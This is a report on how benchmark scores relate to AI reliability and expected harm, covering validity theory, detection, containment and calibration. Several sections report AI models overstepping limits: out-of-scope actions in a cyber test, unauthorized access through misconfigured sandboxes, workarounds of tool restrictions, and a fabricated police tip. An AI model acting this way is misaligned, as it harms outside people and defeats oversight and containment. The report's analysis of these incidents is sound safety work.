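# What evidence a benchmark score must carry to support claims about AI reliability

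## What a benchmark score reports and what a reliability claim says

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluator runs an AI system on the items and publishes the percentage of answers that the rule marks correct, called the headline accuracy. Companies use these percentages to announce and market new models. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the EU's AI Act also uses benchmarks to help show that high-risk systems are accurate and robust enough, and to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

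In engineering, reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. An AI system's reliability depends on how often it errs in actual use, whether anyone notices the errors and stops them before they take effect, and how much harm the rest do. A benchmark score is evidence about how often the system errs, but it carries almost no information about whether people will catch the errors or how much harm they will do, so a score of 95% does not by itself show that a system is reliable.

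### How a score is made

Each benchmark item has an input, such as a question, a bug report or a customer's request, and a reference for checking the output, which is a correct answer, a set of software tests or a list of criteria for a grader. The references together form the answer key. People write the items and the key themselves or collect them from exams, websites and older datasets.

The evaluator then decides what to test. A model alone turns an input into an output. Most working systems wrap it in a scaffold, the software that supplies prompts, tools, retries and memory. The score then measures the model and scaffold together, and the same model may score differently in another scaffold.

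A run is one attempt at one item. Most language models choose their output partly at random, so two runs on the same item can give different results, and the evaluator has to decide how many times to run each item. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, compares each output with the answer key and gives it a mark, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. With *n* items and *k* runs of each, the score is the sum of all the marks divided by *n* × *k*.

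Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions about a company's travel expense rules. A system that answers each question once and gets 380 right scores 95%. If the evaluator instead runs every question 20 times, two systems could each give 7,600 correct answers out of 8,000 for different reasons. One could answer the same 380 questions correctly every time and always fail the other 20, while the other could answer each of the 400 questions correctly in 19 of its 20 runs. Both would score 95%, so the score alone can't distinguish them.

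A January 2026 draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides benchmark evaluation into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, NIST recommends automated benchmarks to organizations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that these tests cannot meet every evaluation objective.

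Four quantities are easy to confuse with the headline percentage or with one another:

- The **error rate** is the share of tasks a system gets wrong under stated conditions. In the expense example it is 5% on the benchmark, provided the answer key is right.
- **Benchmark accuracy** is the expected performance on exactly the items in the benchmark. It is the figure on which the average would settle if the evaluator ran the same 400 questions over and over.
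- **Generalized accuracy** is the expected performance on the wider population of similar items, for instance all the questions that the same authors might have written about the same rules.
- The **deployment error rate** is the error rate on the tasks a system meets in actual use, such as the questions that employees really send, with their typing mistakes and missing receipts.

NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation notes that evaluators do not always make clear whether the single percentage they report estimates benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy.

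### What reliability means

Most AI guidance now takes its definition of reliability from ISO and IEC, the two bodies that publish worldwide technical standards. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology, defines a system's reliability as its ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". NIST adopted this wording in its AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) describes reliability as a goal for the system's correct operation over a period that may be its whole lifetime.

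A system can perform "as required" only if somebody has set a requirement. On a benchmark, a failure is an answer that doesn't match the answer key, but in use the operator decides what counts as a failure. If the expense assistant only drafts replies and a clerk corrects them before they go out, the company may reasonably count only the wrong answers that reach an employee.

The time interval can be in any unit that suits the product, and ISO/IEC gives calendar time, operating cycles and distance run as examples. For an AI system the natural unit is often the task. If a system fails on each task with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, the chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 0.05 that chance is about 60% for 10 tasks, 36% for 20 and 0.6% for 100. Real failures often cluster, which makes a long run without failure more likely than the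 formula suggests, but the chance still depends on the number of tasks. A 95% success rate therefore needs a stated interval before it can count as a reliability figure.

The "given conditions" include the mode of operation, the stress on the system, its environment and its maintenance. NIST therefore wants evaluators to pair any accuracy measurement with a test set that represents the expected conditions of use.

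ISO/IEC treats capability as a measure of an entity's capacity and ability to achieve its objectives, which describes what a system can do, not how dependably it does it. A pocket calculator, for example, has very little capability but very high reliability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission by researchers who measure the reliability of AI agents, applies this distinction to benchmarks. Two models with identical accuracy can differ in the same way as the two expense systems. If a model fails on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks, its operator can route those tasks to a person, which isn't possible if it fails on different tasks each time. The researchers also object that accuracy counts every failure alike, so returning a result in the wrong format counts the same as deleting a production database.

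In psychology, "reliability" means how consistent a measurement is when someone repeats it. This report calls that property score repeatability, since it belongs to the measurement rather than the system being tested. If the expense benchmark gives 61%, 60% and 61% on three occasions, the score is highly repeatable, but the system still gets about two questions in five wrong. Repeatability does matter, because a score that changes by ten points between runs is weak evidence for anything. Evaluators have often neglected it. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 language model benchmarks, no more than ten of which included repeated evaluations or reports of statistical significance.

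### Validity belongs to inferences

Psychologists faced the question of what a test score can support long before language models existed. The central text is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, in which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called it naive to ask whether a test is valid. "One does not validate a test," they wrote, "but only a principle for making inferences." People can draw many inferences from a single test, some valid and others not.

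Their account separates several ways of reading a score, each of which needs its own evidence. A tester may want to treat the items as a sample of a larger universe of items. That reading, which they called content validity, requires a definition of the universe and a systematic way of sampling from it. Or the tester may want to predict something outside the test, which requires a measured relation between test scores and the outcome. In their example, the score on a block test may predict something an employer cares about, even though the employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure, matters when neither a universe of items nor an outcome fully defines that property. Anxiety was a typical example in 1955, as "reasoning ability" is for AI benchmarks.

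The US professional standards for educational and psychological testing take the same view. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) opens by defining validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support particular interpretations of scores for particular uses. Some theorists reject this definition and keep the older textbook view that validity is a property of the test itself, which either measures its target or does not. On that view, a well-built AI benchmark would seem to support whatever people conclude from it, but if validity depends on the interpretation, the same 95% score can be sound support for one conclusion and no support for another.

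Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned the inferential view into a procedure. The person interpreting a score first writes out the chain of reasoning from the score to the final statement or decision, including every assumption. Kane called this the interpretive argument. The evidence for each link is then weighed in a second argument, the validity argument, starting with the most doubtful link. Kane insisted on writing out the chain because testers otherwise tend to collect whichever evidence is easiest to get and treat it as a complete answer. A benchmark with thousands of items and a carefully computed average can have the same fault if the doubtful link is the one between the items and the job.

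The complaint that people misuse scores is old. Kane quotes the psychometrician Robert Ebel, who said in 1961 that everyone praised validity but few did good work in its name. In AI, the complaint has grown as benchmarks have become more common. Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticize benchmarking, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation of the data, weak construct validity, commercial pressure, gaming, and tests that become too easy for newer models. They conclude that benchmarks are currently ill-suited to be the only, or even the main, source of the assurances that policy makers want.

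To reach that conclusion, the team started from well-cited critical papers, followed their references, and kept only works whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks. This collection can therefore show which faults exist and that researchers in many fields have found them, but not what share of benchmarks have them.

### Five claims that people rest on one score

Suppose again that a system has scored 95%. People may use that number to support any of these claims:

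1. The system scored 95% on these items.
2. It would score about 95% on similar items.
3. It errs on about 5% of tasks in actual use.
4. Few of its errors go unnoticed.
5. The expected harm is acceptable.

Each claim is further than the last from the marks that the grader gave, and each depends on facts that the previous one did not involve. A later claim does not necessarily imply an earlier one. For example, a tool that suggests films may err on 30% of requests and harm nobody, which would make claim 5 true and claim 3 false. The tool's owner could defend claim 5 without any benchmark, but nobody could establish it from the 95% score alone.

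A reliability claim in the engineering sense concerns operation, so it goes beyond claims 1 and 2, which concern only test items. Which of the other three claims it most resembles depends on what the requirement counts as a failure. If every wrong answer counts, it amounts to claim 3 with an interval attached. If only the wrong answers that a reviewer misses count, it is closer to claim 4, and if only serious losses count, it is closer to claim 5.

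Teachers of medicine and other professions already separate the early steps. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer, treats them as distinct inferences. The first is that a score captures the performance an examiner observed, supported by careful wording and scoring of the items. The second is that the total reflects performance across the whole domain of the test, supported by the sampling plan and the number of items. The third is that performance in the test reflects performance in real life, supported by the authenticity of the setting.

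**Claim 1** describes a past result. It needs a description of the system, the number of runs and a sound answer key. If 12 of the 400 reference answers in the expense benchmark are wrong, the grader still marked 95% of the answers correct, but the share that were actually correct may differ. The ISO/IEC definition of accuracy allows for the same gap, since it refers to closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true".

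**Claim 2** also covers a population of similar items, so the evaluator has to say which items count as similar, show that the tested ones represent them, and rule out that the system had already seen the tested ones. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 check in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave OpenAI's GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The model regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later. Its score on the older problems was accurate but did not predict its performance on new problems of the same kind.

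**Claim 3** also covers the conditions in which people use the system, including the mix of tasks, the users and changes over time. Another case in the same review shows how claim 2 can hold while claim 3 fails. A model detected collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that it was recognizing chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% on images without drains. The model would have scored just as high on more X-rays from the same collection, but a detector matters most for patients whose collapsed lungs nobody has found yet, and those patients have no drains.

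If the hypothetical expense assistant handles 10,000 requests a month with a 5% error rate in deployment, it gives 500 wrong answers a month. If real requests are harder than the test questions and the error rate is 12%, it gives 1,200.

**Claim 4** adds the detection rate, the share of errors that someone notices before anyone relies on them. A benchmark's grader can find errors with an answer key, but in actual use there is no key. If a model gives 500 wrong answers, clerks who notice 90% of them miss 50, while clerks who notice 20% miss 400. A benchmark score of 95% is compatible with either outcome. Detection depends heavily on what the errors look like. A hotel allowance of €90,000 is easy to notice, but one of €140 where the rule allows €120 probably is not. Eriksson and colleagues found that benchmarks are commonly criticized for measuring success while providing little or no information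 about the particular ways in which a model goes wrong.

**Claim 5** adds two more quantities and a judgment. The containment rate is the share of undetected errors that are stopped or reversed before they do harm, as when the accounts department recovers a mistaken payment at the end of the month. Severity is the size of the harm done by an error that escapes both detection and containment. NIST asks evaluators to account for some types of failure causing greater harm than others, which a plain percentage of correct answers cannot do because it weights every item equally. Nobody can measure what is "acceptable", even with all these quantities, so someone with the authority to do so has to decide how much expected harm the system's benefits justify and who may be made to bear it.

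## Why an error rate alone does not tell how much harm follows

Before anyone can decide whether the harm from an AI system is acceptable, they need an estimate of how much to expect. The expected harm per task is the average loss over all tasks, including the many on which nothing goes wrong. It is the product of four factors:

**expected harm per task = error rate × (1 − detection rate) × (1 − containment rate) × mean severity**

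The error rate here is the rate in deployment. Multiplying it by the two terms in brackets gives the rate of errors that escape both detection and containment. Mean severity is the average loss from those errors. The loss can be measured in dollars, working hours or injuries, as long as the unit stays the same throughout.

### Origins in risk analysis

The formula is a simple case of a method that engineers developed for nuclear reactors and other hazardous plants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a list of triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*), each with a scenario, its probability and its damage. One scenario for an AI system is that it errs, nobody notices and no safeguard intervenes. The product of the formula's first three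 factors is the probability of this scenario, and mean severity is its damage.

Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which includes the chance that the danger causes loss. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. They expressed this as risk = hazard ÷ safeguards and counted awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is in less danger from it. In these terms, an error rate describes the hazard, while detection and containment are safeguards.

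Kaplan and Garrick found the common definition of risk as "probability times consequence" misleading because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same thing. Their objection applies to expected harm too. Suppose one system causes ten losses of $100 every month and another causes a single loss of $120,000 about once in ten years. Both have an expected harm of $1,000 a month, but a small firm might survive only the first. Kaplan and Garrick therefore preferred a risk curve, which plots, for every amount of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. Expected harm is only the mean of the distribution this curve describes. Paté-Cornell, in a much later guide to quantitative risk analysis, likewise describes risk by the probability distribution of the outcomes. The mean is good enough for comparing systems whose losses are all of ordinary size, but not when one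 loss could be ruinous.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which reliability engineers developed for military equipment in the mid-twentieth century, also treats the factors separately. Engineers list the ways each part could fail and rate each one for how often it occurs, how severe its effects are and how hard it is to detect. A typical worksheet entry covers a leaking seal in an aircraft's brakes. The leak is rated occasional but catastrophic, since the aircraft could drift on the runway and hit something. A built-in test that runs every minute would detect it quickly, and the flight computer would report low brake pressure. Engineers still class the risk as unacceptable and call for backup hydraulic channels or seals, which would contain the failure.

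Many FMEA teams multiply the ratings for severity, occurrence and detection into a "risk priority number". The ratings are only ranks, so their product does not measure the amount of harm. A failure mode rated 10, 2 and 2 gets the same 40 as one rated 2, 4 and 5. In 2019, a car industry handbook replaced the number with a rating of each failure mode's need for further action. The formula for expected harm avoids the problem by using actual rates and losses, but somebody has to measure them.

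### A worked example

Two hypothetical systems each handle 10,000 expense claims. System A drafts decisions for clerks, who catch most of its mistakes, and the accounts department recovers the money lost to most of the others. System B is more accurate, but it pays claims directly, its mistakes look more plausible, and the claims are larger.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 98% |
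| Errors in 10,000 tasks | 500 | 200 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 40% |
| Undetected errors | 50 | 120 |
| Containment rate | 80% | 50% |
| Errors that do harm | 10 | 60 |
| Mean severity | $100 | $500 |
| Total harm | $1,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected harm per task | $0.10 | $3.00 |

System B makes 60% fewer errors than System A but does 30 times as much harm. Its errors are six times as likely to go unnoticed, its unnoticed errors are two and a half times as likely to take effect, and each one that takes effect costs five times as much. System B would have to be right on about 99.93% of tasks to reduce its total harm to $1,000 through accuracy alone.

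The error rate still matters. If the company replaced System A with the more accurate model and kept the same clerks, accounts department and small claims, the new model would make 200 errors and do $400 of harm instead of $1,000. Comparing two models by their scores makes most sense in this situation, because everything except the error rate stays the same. The comparison works only if the new model's errors are as easy to notice and cost as little as the old model's, and the scores are not enough to confirm this.

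### Why accuracy leaves the other factors open

The general argument behind the example has four premises:

1. The marks on a benchmark depend only on the system's outputs and the answer key.
2. Whether anyone notices an error also depends on who reads the output, how much time they have and what they can check it against.
3. Whether an unnoticed error takes effect also depends on what the system is able to do and what other people can undo.
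4. How much an error costs depends on what is at stake, which a mark of 0 does not record.

Two deployments can have the same accuracy but differ in all three other factors, so nobody can calculate expected harm from accuracy alone.

Accuracy does not determine how severe a model's errors are or how easily users detect them, though one could argue that a high score is usually indirect evidence of less severe or more easily detected errors. A more capable model might make mostly trivial mistakes, or it might be better at warning users when it is unsure. But *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) warns that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the errors that remain. Showing that a high score indicates less harm therefore requires measuring severity and detection too. Researchers at Princeton have begun to score how severely AI agents break their constraints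 separately from how often they succeed.

### The ceiling argument

There is a better reply, which accepts all four premises. Let *M* be the largest loss that a single error can cause. Detection and containment can only reduce harm, and the mean severity cannot exceed the maximum, so

**expected harm per task ≤ error rate × *M***

If the company never pays more than $2,000 on a claim, and a wrong payment is the only harm an error can cause, a 2% error rate limits the expected harm to $40 per task, or $400,000 over 10,000 tasks, even if nobody catches any mistakes. System B's $30,000 is far below that limit. If the error rate were one in a million, the limit for all 10,000 tasks would be $20, and the company would have little reason to study its detection rate.

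The reply is sound, but the error rate it requires can be very low. To guarantee an expected harm of at most *h* per task, the error rate must be no higher than *h* ÷ *M*, where *M* is the maximum harm from one error. If an error can cost up to $2,000, guaranteeing System A's ten cents per task requires an error rate of at most 0.005%, or one error in 20,000 tasks. Even a perfect score on the 400-question expense benchmark could not establish a rate that low.

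The argument also fails if nobody can say what *M* is. Kaplan and Garrick discuss this problem in connection with the Reactor Safety Study, a US analysis of nuclear accidents. They interpreted the upper end of its risk curves as the "maximum possible damage". Critics objected that a finite analysis cannot cover the infinite list of things that can go wrong, and they worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and proposed adding a category of "other" scenarios to every list. Its probability would be estimated from the available evidence, including the fact that no such scenario had yet occurred. They also pointed out that every alternative to a reactor has unlisted scenarios too.

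An AI agent with access to a company's email, files and bank account can fail in many ways, many of which no one has listed. If the worst plausible loss is $50 million and the error rate is 0.01%, the expected loss is at most $5,000 per task. That bound is correct but too loose for a manager to base a decision on.

Very heavy use can make the total harm large even when errors are rare. At a billion tasks a day, an error rate of one in a million produces 1,000 errors a day, and with a maximum loss of $2,000 per error, losses could reach $2 million a day. The benefits may grow in the same proportion, which is a good reason to accept the higher total if the losses are small and the people who suffer them also enjoy the benefits, but a weaker one if the losses fall on others. The harm per task can also rise with use, because safeguards have a limited capacity. An accounts department that can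 reverse 50 payments a month will not reverse 30,000, so the containment rate may fall as use grows.

The ceiling also holds only if every harmful run counts as an error. Many benchmarks for agents check only the final result, such as whether a file exists or a piece of data has been found, and an agent can do damage and still reach the right result. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise of this type, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. A grader that checked only for the flag would not have recorded these actions.

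The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit the model's cyber abilities were off, so 9 in 43 is not an estimate of how often the model behaves like this in ordinary use. But the case shows that the formula needs another term for harm done in runs that end correctly. Suppose a system gives the right result on 98% of tasks, and in 1% of those successful runs it also deletes a file that costs $300 to replace. The deletions add 0.98 × 0.01 × $300 = $2.94 per task to the expected harm, which would nearly double System B's $3.00. An operator could instead count every such run as an error, but would then need a new error rate, because the published score counts those runs as successes.

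### When the factors depend on one another

The formula is exact only when each factor describes the errors remaining at that step. The containment rate must be the rate for undetected errors, and mean severity must be the mean for errors that were neither detected nor contained. Operators seldom have these figures, and multiplying overall averages instead gives the wrong answer if the errors that are hardest to detect are also the most severe.

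Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system makes 1,000 errors and has no containment. Reviewers notice 95% of the 900 obvious errors, which would cost $20 each, but only 5% of the 100 subtle ones, which would cost $1,000 each.

| | Errors | Noticed | Missed | Cost of each | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 900 | 855 | 45 | $20 | $900 |
| Subtle | 100 | 5 | 95 | $1,000 | $95,000 |
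| All | 1,000 | 860 | 140 | $118 on average | $95,900 |

Reviewers catch 86% of the 1,000 errors, and the average error would cost $118. Multiplying the averages gives 1,000 × 0.14 × $118, or about $16,500. The actual harm is nearly six times as much, because the errors that reviewers miss cost $685 on average.

An operator with records of only the caught errors would make an even worse estimate, because those records omit the errors whose cost it most needs to know. The 860 errors that reviewers noticed would have cost about $26 each. Applying that figure to the 140 missed errors gives an estimate of about $3,600, less than 4% of the true harm.

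The dependence can also reduce the harm. If clerks check every claim above $1,000 twice, they are most likely to catch the costliest errors, and multiplying averages overstates the harm. In either case, the solution is to divide the errors into classes, calculate the harm for each class and add up the results, as in the last column of the table. The classes then correspond to the scenarios in Kaplan and Garrick's list, each with its own probability and damage.

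Detection and containment can also depend on each other. If the clerk who overlooks a mistaken payment is the person who would have to recall it, the company has only one safeguard. A containment rate measured on errors the clerk spotted would be far too high for those the clerk missed.

### Containment

Most containment comes from how an operator sets up a system, including what the system has permission to do. An expense assistant that can read the rules but not access the payment system cannot pay the wrong person. If it has access, a $200 limit on each payment blocks larger mistaken payments and caps the loss from each smaller one. The limit also provides the known maximum that the ceiling argument needs. So when a low error rate does guarantee low harm, the guarantee may depend on a setting that an administrator chose.

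An error does less harm if people can undo it quickly. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, and it may be able to recall a bank transfer for a day or two, but it can't unsend an email. Somebody also has to discover the error in time. If the bank allows two days for a recall, a mistaken transfer found on the first day may cost nothing, but one found on the third day may cost the full amount.

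A confirmation step makes the system wait for approval before it takes an important action. The step prompts a person to look for an error and delays the action while they do, so an analyst can count its effect under detection or containment, but not both. The benefit depends on whether the person reads the request.

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it, but it limits the harm from errors only if it is actually closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. If the environment had been closed,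 the same commands would not have reached any outside systems.

These cases were also difficult to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and reported three incidents in July 2026. That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and the company didn't find a fourth incident, from January, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

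Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard the company added, a classifier that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious ones as they happen. If a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier is meant to automatically block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a human. A review of recent internal tests found no case in which a model had broken out of Anthropic's own sandbox to reach outside resources that were off limits. It did find that models had made use of several configuration mistakes, without compromising any outside system.

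A test of the model alone cannot measure how well a payment limit, backup, approval screen or sandbox limits harm, because these are not part of the model. The model can still affect how well they work, however. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of their own web tool. A restriction that holds for one model may fail for a more resourceful one, so a company that upgrades its model can't assume that the old containment rate still applies.

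An operator can estimate the containment rate by planting known errors in the complete system, after the point where reviewers would see them, and counting how many take effect. If 40 out of 200 planted errors take effect, the containment rate is about 80% for errors like those. The estimate is useful only if the planted errors resemble the ones the system makes on its own.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

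For example, on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company had assigned the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a police site that collects information about unsolved killings.

The model's error was to invent a witness statement. It wrote in the site's tip form that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the site contained no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, give personal data, buy things or send in anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A grader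 that checked only whether the model performed a task on the page might well have marked the run correct.

Anthropic detected the tip too late to prevent any harm. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police on October 7, nine days later. The police, who had not known about the tip until then, called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

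Containment worked, although Anthropic had no part in it. The police searched the website's records, found the tip marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never been forwarded for investigation. One success is not enough to estimate how often containment works. The model had left the name and contact fields empty, and a tip with a name and telephone number might not have been marked as spam.

The harm was small as a result, and Anthropic says that this and the similar cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. The police took a graver view, saying that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators. The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic was describing the harm that occurred, while the police were also concerned with what a false tip can do. If a hundred such tips went to a hundred police forces, some would presumably reach a detective,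 who might spend days looking for a witness who doesn't exist. An estimate of expected harm has to include those cases, even though the one that happened did little damage.

Anthropic's response addressed several of the factors. The company is changing how it trains its models so that they misbehave less often, which should lower the error rate. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which limits the harm from any remaining errors. Access will stay off until the company has confirmed that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these".

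### Benchmarks that grade errors by severity

Severity is the one factor besides the error rate that a benchmark can partly measure, if its graders record how bad each error is. Medical researchers have gone furthest with this. The NOHARM benchmark, by Wu and colleagues, has 100 cases in which a general physician wrote to a specialist for advice about a patient. The researchers based the cases on real messages from Stanford Health Care and changed details to hide the patients' identities. They added 1,000 variants with changes that should not affect the right advice.

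For each case, the team listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug, with 4,249 actions in all. Three physicians independently rated every action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means the doctor should not take it, so recommending it is an error of commission. The harm is more severe the further the rating is from the middle of the scale, with 3 and 7 for mild harm, 2 and 8 for moderate harm, and 1 and 9 for severe harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

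In one case, a patient with advanced skin cancer wanted to continue an infusion treatment after a dangerous reaction to it. A strong answer, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was to hold the next dose and refer the patient urgently to an allergy specialist. A weaker answer, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was to go ahead at a slower rate with protective drugs. A benchmark that marked answers only as right or wrong would deduct no more for advice like Gemini's than for leaving out a routine follow-up visit.

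Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four AI tools that look up medical sources before they answer. Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A reader can more easily question a dangerous drug that an answer recommends than notice that a vital test is missing, because an incomplete answer, in the researchers' words, "looks identical to one that is comprehensive". Harm is therefore more likely than it would be if severe errors were as easy to catch as other errors.

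The researchers also calculated that if the doctor did nothing, there would be a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than with any of the models. This comparison illustrates the observation that opens Kaplan and Garrick's paper, that people cannot avoid risk and can only choose between risks. A severe-error rate of 10% would be alarming if a specialist were in the next room, but it could be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise wait months for advice.

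The benchmark's main score weights mild errors by 1, moderate errors by 8 and severe errors by 24. The researchers tried many combinations of weights and chose one at which small changes hardly altered the ranking of the models. That is a reasonable way to get a stable ranking, but the weights are not based on measurements of harm to patients, so they don't show whether a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Anyone who wants to use the score to estimate harm would have to establish that separately.

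A language model grades the answers, and it agreed with three physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another. However, it often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it, so some of the recorded omissions may be things a competent doctor would have understood anyway.

Other medical tests differ in whether they grade the severity of harm. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines whether models repeat a bad suggestion that a clinician includes in the question. Experts first graded the suggestions on a five-step scale from no harm to death, and the researchers dropped 13 of 259 as harmless. The grades let them see which levels of harm the models were most likely to pass on. Simpler tests report only how often answers are unsafe. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites one by Draelos and colleagues, who put 222 patient questions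 to four models and found unsafe responses in 5% to 13% of cases. This rate is more informative than plain accuracy, but it counts an answer that delays recovery by a day the same as one that could kill.

Even a careful severity grade describes only the harm an error could cause. NOHARM's rates are based on the assumption that a clinician follows the advice exactly as given, so that no error is detected or contained, and Wu and colleagues caution against reading them as rates of real clinical events. To estimate its expected harm, a hospital would still have to find out how many of the errors its doctors notice and how many its pharmacists stop.

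## Whether errors can be detected

An error usually does little harm if somebody notices it before relying on the output. The system can give a warning by stating low confidence or declining to answer. A person can also review the output, or a program can check it. A benchmark score normally doesn't measure how well any of these methods detects errors.

Each method of detecting errors needs its own evidence. An operator who wants to rely on a model's stated confidence needs a record of that confidence and of whether each output was correct, for tasks like those in actual use. A claim that reviewers catch errors needs a trial in which they work under normal conditions on outputs with known errors. The trial has to count the errors they miss and the correct outputs they flag. An automatic check needs the same two counts, plus a list of the kinds of error it cannot find.

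### The system's own confidence

Suppose a system attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to every answer.

**Calibration** is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success. The statistician A. P. Dawid's example was a weather forecaster: on days with a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. To measure calibration, an evaluator sorts the *N* answers into groups with similar confidence. In a group of *n* answers, *c* is the mean confidence and *a* is the share that are right. Adding up over all the groups gives

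**calibration error = Σ (*n* ÷ *N*) × |*a* − *c*|**

**Discrimination** is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If *R* and *W* are the two confidences,

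**AUROC = P(*R* > *W*) + ½ × P(*R* = *W*)**

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The **Brier score** is the mean squared gap between the confidence *c* in each answer and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

**Brier score = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ (*c* − *y*)²**

Lower is better. Confident wrong answers and unconfident right answers both raise the score.

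Three invented systems show how these measures can disagree. Each gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right.

| | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 90% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| System D | 98% on 900 answers (882 right), 18% on 100 (18 right) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| System E | 60% on every right answer, 55% on every wrong one | 0.42 | 1 | 0.17 |

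System C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't indicate which 100 answers are wrong. A clerk with time to check 100 answers would have to pick them at random and see about 10 of the errors. With System D, the clerk could check the 100 answers with low confidence and see 82 of the errors. System E is badly calibrated, but a clerk who checked every answer with confidence below 57% would see all 100 errors and no right answers.

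Discrimination matters more than calibration for finding errors. Calibration matters when somebody has to decide whether a particular answer is safe to use without checking it, or has to choose a cut-off before seeing any outcomes.

The Brier score mixes the two properties, which is why System E has the worst score even though its errors are the easiest to find. A good score also does not imply accuracy, since a system that always answers wrongly and always states a confidence of zero has a perfect Brier score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a way to train language models to state their confidence by combining the Brier score with a reward for correct answers. It also discusses whether a model could still learn to give answers that are certain to be wrong, because the right confidence for them is easy to state.

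An AI system's stated confidence can greatly reduce the amount of human review needed. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a test on a clinical benchmark that used each system's stated confidence to decide which cases people should review. Two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone, but to get 76% of cases right overall, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other only 29.6%, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). The researchers assumed a success rate for the reviewers instead of measuring it, and that assumption made any target above 90% unreachable, however good the AI system.

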